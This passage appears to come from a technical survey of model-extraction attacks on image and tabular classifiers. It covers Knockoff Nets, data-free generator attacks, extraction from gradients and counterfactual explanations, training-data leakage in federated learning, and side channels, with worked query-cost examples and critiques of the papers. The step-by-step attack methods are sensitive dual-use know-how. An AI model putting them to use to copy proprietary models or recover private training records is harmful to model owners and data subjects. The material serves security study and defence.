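| 256 kinds of object | 78.8 | 82.6 (23,300) | 75.4 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 74.2 |
| 200 bird species | 76.5 | 70.3 (6,000) | 68.0 | 65.6 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9 | 74.4 (14,300) | 66.5 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1 | 54.3 (34,100) | 47.7 | 47.0 | 44.6 | 47.7 |

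With random photographs, the copies reached 81% to 96% of their targets' accuracy. Choosing ImageNet or OpenImages changed the result by at most four points, and Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large, diverse set of images will work. In their tests, the older method of Tramèr and colleagues did no better than chance on such targets.

One reason to read these figures with some caution is that the photographs weren't always unrelated. Orekondy and colleagues measured the overlap by counting class names that appear in both data sets, which gives 42% to 44% for the objects, 6% to 15% for the indoor scenes and at most 1% for the birds. But ImageNet's categories include many birds, such as goldfinches, juncos and indigo buntings, so a substitute that learned from ImageNet had seen many pictures of birds even if almost none of the 200 names matched. Only the eye-disease target, with no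 overlap and no similar pictures, is a real test of unrelated data.

For that target, the ratio of the copy's accuracy to the target's also overstates the attack's success. The test set has 200 images for each of the five grades, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The copy trained on random ImageNet photographs has 82% of the target's accuracy (47.7% against 58.1%), but only 73% of the target's margin over guessing (27.7 points against 38.1).

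Pre-training also matters, because both the targets and the substitutes started with weights trained on ImageNet. They already shared a way of processing images, so the attacker had to recover only what the target's owner had added. Atli and colleagues tested the attack on five complex targets and confirmed that it works well. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey that summarises their results, reports that the attack also worked when the substitute's architecture differed from the target's, provided that both networks were pre-trained. The evidence for copying with unrelated photographs is therefore strongest for targets adapted from a public network. This is a very common way to build an image classifier, so the condition doesn't make the attack impractical.

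Orekondy and colleagues also found that larger substitutes did better when the networks were pre-trained. AlexNet, an old and simple design, did worst, and ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 did best. But Pal and colleagues got worse copies when their substitute was too large. Pre-training may explain the difference, since a pre-trained network is less likely to overfit a limited number of answers.

Restricting the answers made the object classifier harder to copy but didn't protect it. Copies trained on only the labels reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy they had with full probability vectors. With the two highest probabilities they reached 91%, and with the five highest, 96%. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals lowered the copies' accuracy by about 1%. The experiment used ImageNet photographs, which suggests why Copycat CNN can work with only labels.

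### A learned policy for choosing images

Choosing images at random wastes queries, for example by sending many dog photos to a bird classifier. The query-selection rules used with the training loop rank individual inputs by the substitute's outputs. Knockoff Nets instead learns which categories of image are worth sending, based on the target's responses to earlier queries.

The attacker needs a pool of images with labels of its own, such as the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and arranges them in a tree with broad groups above narrow ones. Each branch has a score, and a softmax turns the scores of neighbouring branches into probabilities. The attacker then repeats these steps:

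1. Walk down the tree, choosing a branch at random according to its probability, until reaching a category.
2. Send some images from that category to the target.
3. Calculate a reward from the answers.
4. Raise the scores along the chosen path if the reward was above the recent average, and lower them if it was below.

Suppose that there are only two branches, birds and vehicles, each with a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The attacker draws birds and receives a reward of 0.8, when the recent average was 0.3. The update multiplies the difference of 0.5 by a learning rate (1 on the first draw) and by one minus the branch's probability, so the score for birds rises by 0.25. The score for vehicles falls by 0.25. In the next round, the attacker draws birds with a probability of 0.62. (The formula in the paper has a plus sign for the branches that the attacker didn't choose, which must be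 a misprint. With a plus sign, both scores would rise equally here and the attacker would learn nothing.)

Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards, which can be added together:

- *Certainty* is the gap between the target's two highest probabilities. For an answer of cat 0.66, dog 0.24 and fox 0.10, it is 0.42. A high value suggests that the image resembles the target's training data.
- *Diversity* rewards answers that give a class more probability than it has had recently. If the recent averages were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the same answer earns 0.16, all of it from "cat". This stops the attacker from sending the same sort of image over and over.
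- *Loss* is the cross-entropy between the target's answer and the substitute's, so it favours images that the substitute still gets wrong.

They also tried rewarding *uncertainty*, a standard choice in active learning, but it did poorly because the images the target is uncertain about are mostly irrelevant. Similarly, the uncertainty rule Pal and colleagues tested never performed best, though it used the substitute's uncertainty rather than the target's.

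The learned policy worked best where the attacker's pool contained the target's own training images. Orekondy and colleagues built such a pool of 2.2 million images by merging the training sets of all four targets with ImageNet and OpenImages. A random sample of 60,000 images from this pool contains only about 160 of the 6,000 bird images, and a copy trained on such a sample had an accuracy of 68.3%, almost the same as with ImageNet alone. The learned policy directed queries to the relevant part of the pool, and the resulting copy reached the same accuracy with 10,000 queries and 74.7% with 60,000.

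Few attackers have such a pool. Without the target's images, the policy's gains were mostly small, as the table shows. Its largest gain was 4.5 points (birds, with OpenImages), and on the eye-disease target it lost 3.1 points when choosing from ImageNet. Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all targets, but their eye-disease figures contradict this. They explain that this target is confident about every image, so the certainty reward is always high and gives the policy nothing to learn from.

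Even when the gains are small, the policy's choices can reveal the target's purpose. For the bird classifier, the policy came to select birds and other animals more often, so an attacker who didn't know what the target was for could guess it and then collect problem-domain data.

### A face-analysis service

Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that returns a person's facial characteristics, with a confidence score for each. Services of this kind cost $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries at the time. Here the attackers knew what the answers meant. Because the service returned nothing for pictures without a face, they queried it with images chosen at random from two collections of faces: 220,000 celebrity photographs and 98,000 faces cropped from OpenImages.

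The copies reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance for $30 worth of queries. Those trained on OpenImages faces did better, reaching 82% on both test sets, probably because the images were more varied. A ResNet-34 substitute did about as well as a ResNet-101. The test labels came from the service and the team then checked them by hand, so the figures partly measure agreement with the service.

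The best-known demonstration of Knockoff Nets outside the laboratory used data from the target model's own domain. A model owner who refuses unrelated inputs can force an attacker to find related ones, which is easy for faces but would be harder for a specialised medical service.

### Generating the inputs in a contest

An attacker with no images at all can train a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image. In the usual data-free attack, the generator and the substitute have opposite objectives. The generator's is to produce images on which the target and the substitute disagree, and the substitute's is to agree with the target on those images:

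min over *M*′, max over *G*, of E[*L*(*M*′(*G*(*z*)), *M*(*G*(*z*)))].

Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random lists and run them through the generator to get images.
2. Send the images to the target, and run the substitute on the same images.
3. Calculate the disagreement, and adjust the generator's weights to *increase* it.
4. Generate more images, send them to the target, and adjust the substitute's weights to *reduce* the disagreement. The attacker can repeat this step several times before returning to step 1.

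For example, the target might return probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a generated image when the substitute returns 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The absolute differences add up to a disagreement of 0.8. After some training, the substitute returns 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, which reduces the disagreement to 0.2. Images like this one now give the generator little reward, so its training moves it toward images where the two models still differ. The attacker therefore keeps sending queries where the substitute is weakest, without needing a pool of images to choose from.

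In Zhao and colleagues' formula, the generator and the substitute both *minimise* the disagreement between the substitute and the target. Taken literally, this would train the generator to produce images on which the two models already agree, which would be useless as queries. But their text describes generators that look for informative samples, and *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model stealing, describes attacks that maximise the difference between the two models' outputs. *D-ADD* also mentions data-free attacks that generate inputs the target classifies with high confidence. These inputs may look more like the target's training data, but they aren't necessarily informative, since the substitute may already classify them correctly.

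Two attacks from 2021 made this approach well known: MAZE, by Kariyappa and colleagues, and Data-Free Model Extraction (DFME), by Truong and colleagues. Their main difficulty is adjusting the generator, because the attacker needs to know how the target's answer would change if the image changed slightly. Black-box access doesn't provide this, so the attacker has to estimate it from the answers to extra queries on nearby images.

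### What the contest costs

According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, MAZE and DFME need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Each round of MAZE or DFME uses many queries. If the attacker works with batches of 256 images, sends one slightly altered copy of each image for the estimate in step 3, and carries out step 4 five times, one round takes 512 + 1,280 = 1,792 queries. A million queries then allow only about 560 rounds, in which the attacker has to train two networks, one of which starts out producing noise.

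| | Real photographs, Knockoff Nets | Contest, no real images |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 60,000 in the main experiments | 2 million in the 2025 method |
| Accuracy of the copy | 65.6% to 76.2% on three targets and 44.6% to 47.7% on eye disease | 75% on CIFAR-10 |
| Price at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries | $60 to $120 | $2,000 to $4,000 |

The right-hand column uses the figures from *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*. The accuracies aren't comparable, because CIFAR-10, with ten classes and small images, should be much easier than telling 200 bird species apart. The difference in queries would probably be larger on equally hard tasks.

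Correia-Silva and colleagues point out that price isn't always an obstacle, since someone who buys a robot with built-in image recognition can query it as often as they like. For an online service, the number of queries is a more serious problem, because millions of synthetic images from one account are easy to notice. Zhao and colleagues say attackers turn to data-driven attacks when the owner restricts the interface. This seems backwards for attacks without related data, which need more queries than the attacks they are supposed to replace.

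The generator may also settle on a narrow range of images, so that most queries get the same few labels. Its images needn't resemble anything real, so a substitute can agree with the target on all of them and still do badly on the inputs that matter. A pool of real photographs avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that data-free attacks usually take more computing power and may produce less faithful copies.

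### The contest with hard labels

If the target returns only labels, the estimate in step 3 fails. A small change to an image may move the target's probability for "cat" from 0.660 to 0.661, but the label stays "cat", so the estimated change is zero. Sanyal and colleagues proposed an attack for this setting in 2022 called DFMS-HL, where "HL" stands for "hard label".

The attacker can still make progress because they can compute the substitute's gradient exactly without querying the target. Suppose the target labels a generated image "cat" and the substitute gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, so the loss is 0.22. As long as the label stays the same, the loss depends only on the substitute's output, so the attacker can use the substitute's gradient alone to find a change to the image that increases the loss. If the change lowers the substitute's probability for "cat" to 0.1 and the target still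 returns "cat", the loss rises to 2.30, and the attacker has found an image that is very useful for training the substitute.

The substitute's gradient is misleading only at the target's decision boundary, where the label jumps. Labels are most informative there, so the attacker lacks reliable guidance where it would be most useful. Some services also return explanations of their answers, and Zhao and colleagues report that an attack called MEGEX uses them to make data-free extraction more efficient.

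### Whether "data-free" still fits

In the contest just described, all the information about images comes from the target's answers, so "data-free" is accurate if the substitute also starts from random weights. Papers on many newer attacks use this term, or a similar one, more loosely.

An attacker who uses a public image generator such as Stable Diffusion doesn't have to collect images or run the contest. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber used images from such a generator to copy CIFAR-10 classifiers about as accurately as the contest method in the table, with far fewer queries. Their attacker sent no photographs to the target, but the generator and the pre-trained substitute had both been trained on real ones. The attack in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* also depends on a generator that someone else trained on real pictures.

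An attacker also has to know the target's classes to get pictures of them from a public generator, whereas the class names are irrelevant in the contest. In this respect, querying with Stable Diffusion images is closer to problem-domain extraction than to the contest. The attacker knows the domain but queries with imitations of related data instead of real data, which somewhat lowers fidelity.

Surveys don't separate these cases either. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) divides extraction attacks into data-free, data-based, and functionality and architecture cloning, so the first two categories depend on whether the attacker has data and the last on what the attacker copies. To judge a result, it's more useful to know whether the queries were real inputs, whether the generator was trained on real inputs, and whether the substitute was pre-trained. An attack that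 uses no real data at any of these stages is the hardest to carry out, but only this kind would work equally well on a target whose data are rare. If few retinal scans are public, for example, an attacker can't find many to use as queries, and a public generator probably produces poor ones because it had few to train on.

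## Using gradients and explanations

An attacker with black-box access has to estimate the target's gradients, as in attacks that train a generator against a substitute model. But some services reveal gradients to explain their decisions, and some joint training schemes send them to every participant.

A gradient with respect to the input shows how the model behaves around that input, which helps an attacker copy the model. A gradient with respect to the parameters shows how to adjust the model after it has processed particular training records. Someone who receives this second kind of gradient often already has the model, and learns about the records instead.

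### Input gradients published as explanations

A service can explain an image classifier's answer with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can quickly reconstruct a model from such gradients.

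An attacker can extract a linear model with one query that returns both the output and its gradient. The output of 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 rises by 2 for each unit of *x*₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of *x*₂, so its gradient at every input is (2, −1), which are the weights. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the weights multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. With the same weights and bias, the model returns *p* = 0.6225 at the input (0, 0), and its gradient there is (0.470, −0.235). Dividing the gradient by 0.6225 × 0.3775 = 0.235 gives the weights (2, −1), and the log-odds of *p* give the bias of 0.5. Without gradients, the attacker would need three queries for this model, or 785 for one that takes 784 pixels.

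Milli and colleagues also prove a result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of *h* neurons. They assume that the neurons have no biases and that their weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs. Like the attacks that use only outputs, theirs looks for bends, but it doesn't have to estimate the gradients on either side:

1. Find a bend on a random line by halving the interval between two points with different gradients. The difference between the gradients gives one neuron's weights, up to sign.
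2. Continue along the line until every neuron has turned up.
3. Query the outputs at *h* points and at their mirror images, and solve 2*h* linear equations for the signs.

For the function 3 · max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂), step 1 recovers either (6, −3) or (−6, 3). The attacker writes the output as *s*₁ · max(0, 6*x*₁ − 3*x*₂) + *s*₂ · max(0, −6*x*₁ + 3*x*₂) and queries (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The outputs are 6 and 0, so *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₂ = 0, and (6, −3) is correct.

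The number of queries grows as *h* log *h* and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A network with 784 inputs and 32 such neurons has 25,120 parameters, and each query returns 785 numbers (the gradient and the output), so any method needs at least 32 queries. The attacks that had only the outputs of a network this size took at least 301,000 queries.

The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks. For those, Milli and colleagues trained a substitute to match both the target's answers and its gradients by adding the squared distance between the two models' gradients to the usual loss. The table shows roughly how much this reduced the number of queries.

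| Target | Task | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | Handwritten digits | 1,000-fold |
| Two-layer or small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 100-fold |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | at least 100-fold |
| VGG11 or ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold |

The substitute for the convolutional digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. Gradients reduce the number of queries less for the larger networks. A CIFAR-10 gradient contains 3,072 numbers and a probability vector only ten, so even with a tenth as many queries, the attacker learns much less from each number. The substitute's architecture also matters. Gradients cut the number of queries tenfold when a VGG11 copied a ResNet-18, but very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

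Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images. With random noise as queries, 10 gradients produced a copy of the convolutional digit classifier with 84% accuracy, compared with 71% from 10,000 ordinary answers. These figures apply to a service that returns raw gradients at full precision, which Milli and colleagues call hypothetical. A saliency map shown only as a coloured picture would presumably reveal less.

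### Feature-importance scores

Many explanations give each feature a score for how much it contributed to the answer. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP, a widely used method, calculates this score by multiplying the feature's weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose the model is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 and the averages of *x*₁ and *x*₂, which the attacker doesn't know, are 3 and 4.

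| Query | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −4 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | −2 | 2 |

Each feature rose by 1 and the scores changed by 2 and −1, which are the weights. The attacker can then solve for the averages too, and so learn something about the owner's data. Two queries are enough for any number of features.

For nonlinear models the scores depend on the input, so the attacker has to train a substitute on them. LIME, another common explanation method, fits a simple linear model to the target's behaviour around one input, so its coefficients are close to an input gradient. Processing the gradients before publishing them may do little to prevent extraction. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at several slightly altered copies of the input to produce a cleaner saliency map, was practically as useful for extraction as the raw gradient.

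### Counterfactual explanations

A bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant that a salary 500 higher and a credit score 100 higher would have changed the decision. This is a counterfactual explanation, an input close to the original that the model puts in a different class. It gives an attacker a labelled example just across the decision boundary, and such examples are usually hard to find.

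*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes an attack that trains a substitute on both the queries and their counterfactuals. With two classes, each query adds one example of each class, which balances the training data. The targets were small neural networks that predicted income (Adult Income), reoffending (COMPAS) and credit card default (Default Credit). The attacker knew the data distribution but not the architecture, and kept the best of five guessed architectures. The table gives fidelity in percent. The last column is for a substitute trained on labels alone, using every input the attacker had.

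| Data set | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 88.99 | 92.21 | 94.89 | 81.28 (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 89.12 | 90.08 | 93.43 | 85.04 (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 96.90 | 97.52 | 98.03 | 88.52 (4,948 queries) |

The comparison with labels alone probably overstates the attack's advantage. On Adult Income and Default Credit, the substitutes trained on labels had exactly the same fidelity and accuracy whether or not the attacker knew the architecture. Their accuracies, 76.06% and 77.86%, also almost exactly match the larger class's share of each public data set. These substitutes had probably learned to predict the larger class for everyone, which a better training procedure would have avoided.

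On Adult Income, an attacker who knew nothing about the data and sent 1,000 uniformly random queries reached about 85% fidelity, only a few points better than always giving the same answer. An attacker who knew each feature's individual distribution reached about 93%. Several counterfactuals per query raised fidelity further. Because the attacker can choose all the queries in advance and needs few of them, Aïvodji and colleagues expect monitoring to have trouble telling them from ordinary customers' queries.

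Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) found that using counterfactuals this way can put the substitute's boundary in the wrong place, a problem they call decision boundary shift. Suppose a model approves everyone with a score above 50. The attacker queries 10 and gets 51 as the counterfactual. A substitute trained on these two points tends to put its boundary midway between them, at about 30, because the training data don't show that 51 is much closer to the true boundary than 10 is. The attacker can average out the shift with more queries, but Wang and colleagues' attack, DualCF, instead sends the counterfactual back as a new query. The counterfactual of 51 is 49, and the midpoint of that pair is 50, the true boundary.

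For a linear model, a counterfactual and the counterfactual of that counterfactual provably give the whole boundary. With the model 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5, a query might return (−0.2, 0.6), and querying that point might return (0.2, 0.4). Their midpoint, (0, 0.5), lies on the boundary, and their difference, (0.4, −0.2), is proportional to the weights. As with an attack on labels, the overall scale of the weights and bias remains unknown. The proof assumes that the service returns the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance and stops equally far past the boundary each time. A service that changes as few features as possible, or never changes age or race, would reveal points near the boundary but not necessarily the boundary's direction.

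Wang and colleagues ran each attack 100 times on two artificial and three real data sets, with neural networks as targets. DualCF agreed with the target more often than the earlier attack with few queries, and its results varied less from run to run. The gap closed as the number of queries grew. Asking for counterfactuals at a higher confidence threshold doesn't remove the shift, because neural networks tend to be over-confident and can assign 90% probability to inputs near the boundary. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses the problem with the theory of polytopes (shapes with flat sides) and proposes other ways to deal with the shift.

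### Gradients shared in joint training

In ordinary federated learning, a participant doesn't need an extraction attack, because the server sends everyone the current model in every round. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, point out that someone could join, contribute nothing and keep the model.

The updates that participants send back can instead expose their data. Suppose a participant computes the loss gradient for a logistic regression with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 on a single record, (3, 1), whose true label is 0. The model gives *p* = 0.996, so the gradient is 0.996 × (3, 1) = (2.988, 0.996) for the weights and 0.996 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the record exactly.

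Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that shared gradients also leak training data from deeper networks. Their attack starts with a random input and a random label, computes the gradient they would produce on the same model, and adjusts both until that gradient matches the shared one. They recovered images pixel by pixel and texts token by token. The most effective defence they found that doesn't change the training settings was gradient pruning, which drops part of the gradient. The five-class scheme lists this attack with the gradient-based attacks, although it recovers training data rather than a model.

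In split federated learning, each participant holds only the model's early layers, and the server keeps the rest secret. For every training example, a participant runs the early layers and sends their output to the server with the label. The server completes the calculation and returns only the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, never a prediction. The participant uses this gradient to update the early layers.

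An attacker who joins as a participant can ask for input gradients of the hidden part of the model on the server, and can choose the label each time. If the server kept only one linear layer and a softmax, this would reveal the layer's weights almost directly. Sending the same input once with the label "cat" and once with "dog" returns two gradients whose difference is the difference between the two classes' weights. For servers with more layers, Li and colleagues propose five attacks that produce approximate copies, assuming that the attacker knows the architecture of the hidden part but not its parameters.

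- Craft-ME starts from random images and uses the returned gradients to change them until the loss for a chosen label is small. It then trains a substitute on the resulting images.
- GAN-ME trains a generator to produce such images.
- GM-ME trains the substitute until its gradients match the server's on photographs of other subjects.
- Train-ME ignores the gradients and trains the missing layers on a few of the real training images.
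- SoftTrain-ME also has real images, and uses the gradients for wrong labels to estimate how similar the classes are.

The participants were fine-tuning the target, a VGG-11 with 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the copies' accuracy in percent. For the baseline, the attacker trains a model from scratch on the same 1,000 images, without using the early layers.

| Attack | Real training images | 2 layers on the server | 5 layers | 8 layers |
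|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | none | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 |
| GAN-ME | none | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 |
| GM-ME | none (CIFAR-100 instead) | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 |
| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 |
| Train-ME | 1,000 | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 |

The paper's headline result is a copy with over 90% accuracy when the server keeps five layers. Both attacks that achieve this had real training images, and the better one used no gradients, so this is evidence that the early layers are very useful to an attacker with a little data. The evidence for leakage through gradients is in the first three rows, where the attacker had none of the target's training images and still got a good copy if the server kept few layers.

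Those three attacks worked much less well when the participants trained the model from scratch, because the server's layers kept changing and gradients from different rounds therefore came from different models. Their best copy had 86% accuracy with two layers on the server and 40% with five. (Li and colleagues' text gives the 86% for five layers, but their table lists it under two.) Sending artificial images also lowered the target model's accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points.

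Keeping more layers on the server makes extraction harder, but participants then send outputs that have passed through fewer layers, so the server can reconstruct their images more easily. Li and colleagues also tried penalising large weights in the early layers. This made Train-ME less effective but lowered the model's accuracy to 90.43% at the mildest setting.

### Estimating gradients from answers

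If nobody supplies gradients, an attacker can approximate them from differences between answers. Let *e*ᵢ be the change that raises the *i*-th number of the input by 1 and leaves the others alone. For a small step ε,

∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ (*f*(*x* + ε*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)) / ε.

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so estimating the full gradient takes 3,073 queries, one for the original and one for each altered copy. A 224 × 224 colour image takes 150,529. If each answer is a probability vector, the same queries are enough to estimate the gradient for every class.

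Random directions are cheaper. The attacker draws *m* random directions *u*₁ to *u*ₘ, each of length 1, and calculates

gradient ≈ (*d*/*m*) · Σ [(*f*(*x* + ε*u*ₖ) − *f*(*x*)) / ε] *u*ₖ,

where *d* is the number of numbers in the input. This takes *m* + 1 queries. Suppose that the true gradient is (6, −3) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The slope in that direction is 6 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the estimate is 2 × 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92), which is poor. The direction (0.8, −0.6) gives (10.56, −7.92). The average of the two is exactly (6, −3), because the directions are at right angles and there are as many of them as inputs.

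With few directions, the estimate is mostly noise. The cosine of its angle to the true gradient is typically about √(*m*/(*m* + *d*)), where 1 would be a perfect match. For a 32 × 32 colour image, this gives:

| Directions | Queries | Typical cosine | Angle to the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 89° |
| 10 | 11 | 0.06 | 87° |
| 100 | 101 | 0.18 | 80° |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.50 | 60° |
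| 3,072 | 3,073 | 0.71 | 45° |

In the last row, random directions use as many queries as the full estimate but give a much worse result, because they overlap. Even a single direction is useful, though, since its estimate has a positive component along the true gradient if the step is small enough. Over many images, these components add up while the noise tends to cancel.

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) use such estimates to train a generator and report that weak estimates are good enough. Their attack, DFME, uses one direction per image, compared with ten for MAZE. Both attacks estimate the gradient with respect to the image rather than the generator's weights, because there may be millions of weights. The attacker owns the generator and can calculate exactly how its weights affect the image.

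Truong and colleagues also found that the choice of loss matters. The usual loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, has a gradient that shrinks towards zero as the substitute approaches the target, which leaves the generator little to learn from. They instead used the sum of absolute differences between the two models' logits, estimating the target's logits from its probabilities. Their substitutes reached 99% of the target's accuracy on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million.

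An attacker doesn't need to estimate input gradients if the service publishes them. DFME makes rough estimates and uses 1,792 queries per round in total, so 20 million queries allow about 11,000 rounds. Full estimates would take about 788,000 queries per round and allow only 25 rounds. *MEGEX* (2021) calculates that its attack, which uses published gradients, needs six-sevenths as many queries per round as DFME and three-eighths as many as MAZE. The saving over DFME is small, so the main benefit should come from having the exact gradient instead of an estimate almost at right angles to it.

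*DiMEx* (2026) criticises the contest for wasting queries at the start, when the generator produces noise. Its attack searches the latent space of a diffusion model, the compressed representation from which the model produces images, and assumes a budget typically below 100,000 queries. Like the attacks that use Stable Diffusion, it depends on a generator that someone else has trained.

### Grouping pixels to save queries

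Attackers with real photographs can also use estimated gradients as extra information about each photograph. Estimating the full gradient takes far too many queries for images of ordinary size. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides each photograph into superpixels, connected regions of similar colour and texture. Its attack, SuperPixel Sample Gradient, changes all the pixels of a region together, separately for red, green and blue. It then applies the same finite difference as before to the whole region instead of a single pixel, which gives one number for each region and colour.

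The attacker then discards regions whose gradient is less than half of the largest one, treating positive and negative values separately, and rescales the rest. This removes much of the noise. The substitute trains on the target's answers as usual, with an extra penalty when its own gradients, averaged over the same regions, point in a different direction.

According to the paper, this reduces the number of queries per image from about a million to about a hundred, but its experiments used even fewer. With 10,000 photographs the attack used 132,000 queries, or about 13 per photograph, which corresponds to about four regions in three colours. Dividing the photographs more finely raised the accuracy of a copied classifier of 200 bird species from 55.47% to 59.33%, but took 14 times as many queries. The regions have to follow the contents of the picture. Cutting it into a regular grid gave only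 19.09% accuracy, even with 2.7 million queries.

With 20,000 photographs and 271,000 queries, the copy of the bird classifier had an accuracy of 61.21% and a fidelity of 67.48%. Data-free attacks that had the same number of photographs to guide their generators reached at most 56.39% accuracy and 58.44% fidelity, with 451,000 to 1.3 million queries. The paper also reports results for 256 kinds of object, but the figures for three of the four rival attacks match other attacks' bird results to the second decimal, so at least one set must be a copying error.

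SuperPixel Sample Gradient makes most sense when photographs are scarce and queries are cheap. On the eye-disease classifier, Knockoff Nets reached its best accuracy, 54.7%, with 140,000 photographs, and SuperPixel Sample Gradient passed that accuracy with 130,000. At about 14 queries per photograph, SuperPixel Sample Gradient would use well over a million extra queries to save those 10,000 photographs.

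The step size is a practical problem. The attack changes pixels by 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, which are 0.004 apart. An attacker who can only upload such files needs a step about 400 times larger. A service that rounds its probabilities could also hide the effect of a small step.

The small step also casts doubt on Zhao, Deng and colleagues' argument that the attack evades PRADA, the detector that looks for unusual distances between queries. They reason that changing at least 900 pixels at once keeps the copies from being suspiciously close to the original. But even changing 12,500 pixels, about a quarter of the image, by 0.00001 each moves the image by only 0.001, and two different photographs would be many thousands of times farther apart. They do report distances close to a bell curve in their test, so the detector may have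 missed the copies for some other reason.

### Why labels alone defeat simple differences

When a service returns only hard labels, a small step usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero, as in the data-free contest. Averaging over more directions doesn't help if every estimate is zero. Some larger steps will cross the boundary, but the estimate is then a jump of fixed size divided by ε, which doesn't measure how steep the model is. *CaBaGe* (2024) notes that DFME's estimates do poorly in this setting, and *MisGUIDE* (2024) notes that both DFME and MAZE assume access to probabilities.

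Some published "hard-label" results don't involve this problem. In the hard-label experiments with SuperPixel Sample Gradient, for example, the service also returns the predicted class's probability, which changes smoothly and gives usable differences. Even so, the best copy of the bird classifier had 34.12% accuracy, compared with 61.21% from full probability vectors.

An attacker who has only labels can still find the gradient's direction at the boundary, though not its size. They repeatedly halve the interval between two inputs with different labels until they have a point on the boundary, then query the model at many small random steps from that point. Adding up the steps that lead to one label and subtracting those that lead to the other gives a direction roughly perpendicular to the boundary. This takes many queries, because each label gives at most one bit about the direction and the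 attacker has to repeat the process for each point of interest. DFMS-HL avoids these queries by using the substitute's gradients instead.

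## Reading a model through side channels

Every attack described so far uses something the target returns on purpose, such as a label, a probability vector, an explanation or a gradient. Side-channel attackers instead learn about the model from how the machine behaves while running it, including how long it takes, which memory locations it reads, how much power it draws and the weak electromagnetic field it gives off. Most of them still send inputs to the target, but returning only labels doesn't stop them.

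Zhao and colleagues divide side-channel attacks into those that use software channels and those that use hardware channels. To use a software channel, the attacker usually runs a program on the same machine as the model. To use a hardware channel, the attacker usually has to be near the device or possess it, which is easy when a company sells cameras, drones or cars with its model installed.

### What the amount of work reveals

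The size of a layer determines how much work the machine does. A fully connected layer, in which every unit uses every input, performs one multiplication per weight. With 1,000 inputs and 500 units it performs 500,000 multiplications, and with 100 inputs and 50 units only 5,000. The values of the weights usually don't change this count, but they do slightly change how much power the chip uses, because its power use depends on the numbers it processes. An attacker can therefore learn about an architecture from fairly coarse traces, but needs much finer measurements to recover the weights.

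A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 units performs 500,000 multiplications, and so does a layer with 2,000 inputs and 250 units, so an attacker who times only the multiplications can't tell them apart. Other parts of the trace can distinguish them, because the first layer applies its activation function 500 times and the second 250 times. The attacker also often knows the size of the model's input, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. If the model takes 1,000 features and its first layer performs 500,000 multiplications, that layer has 500 units. If the next layer performs 50,000, it has 100 units. A mistake in an early layer would carry over to the later ones, though.

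Image models have the same problem with their filters, the small grids of weights that a convolution layer slides across an image. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret et al., 2024) compares a 3 × 4 filter with a 4 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 image. Both fit in 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications, but their electromagnetic traces differed. On a 224 × 224 image, a 1 × 4 filter needs 198,016 multiplications and a 2 × 2 filter needs 198,916. Their traces looked alike at first glance and differed slightly in timing. Every architecture attack the paper reviews assumes square filters, so it could mistake the 1 × 4 filter for the 2 × 2 one.

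### Shared processor caches

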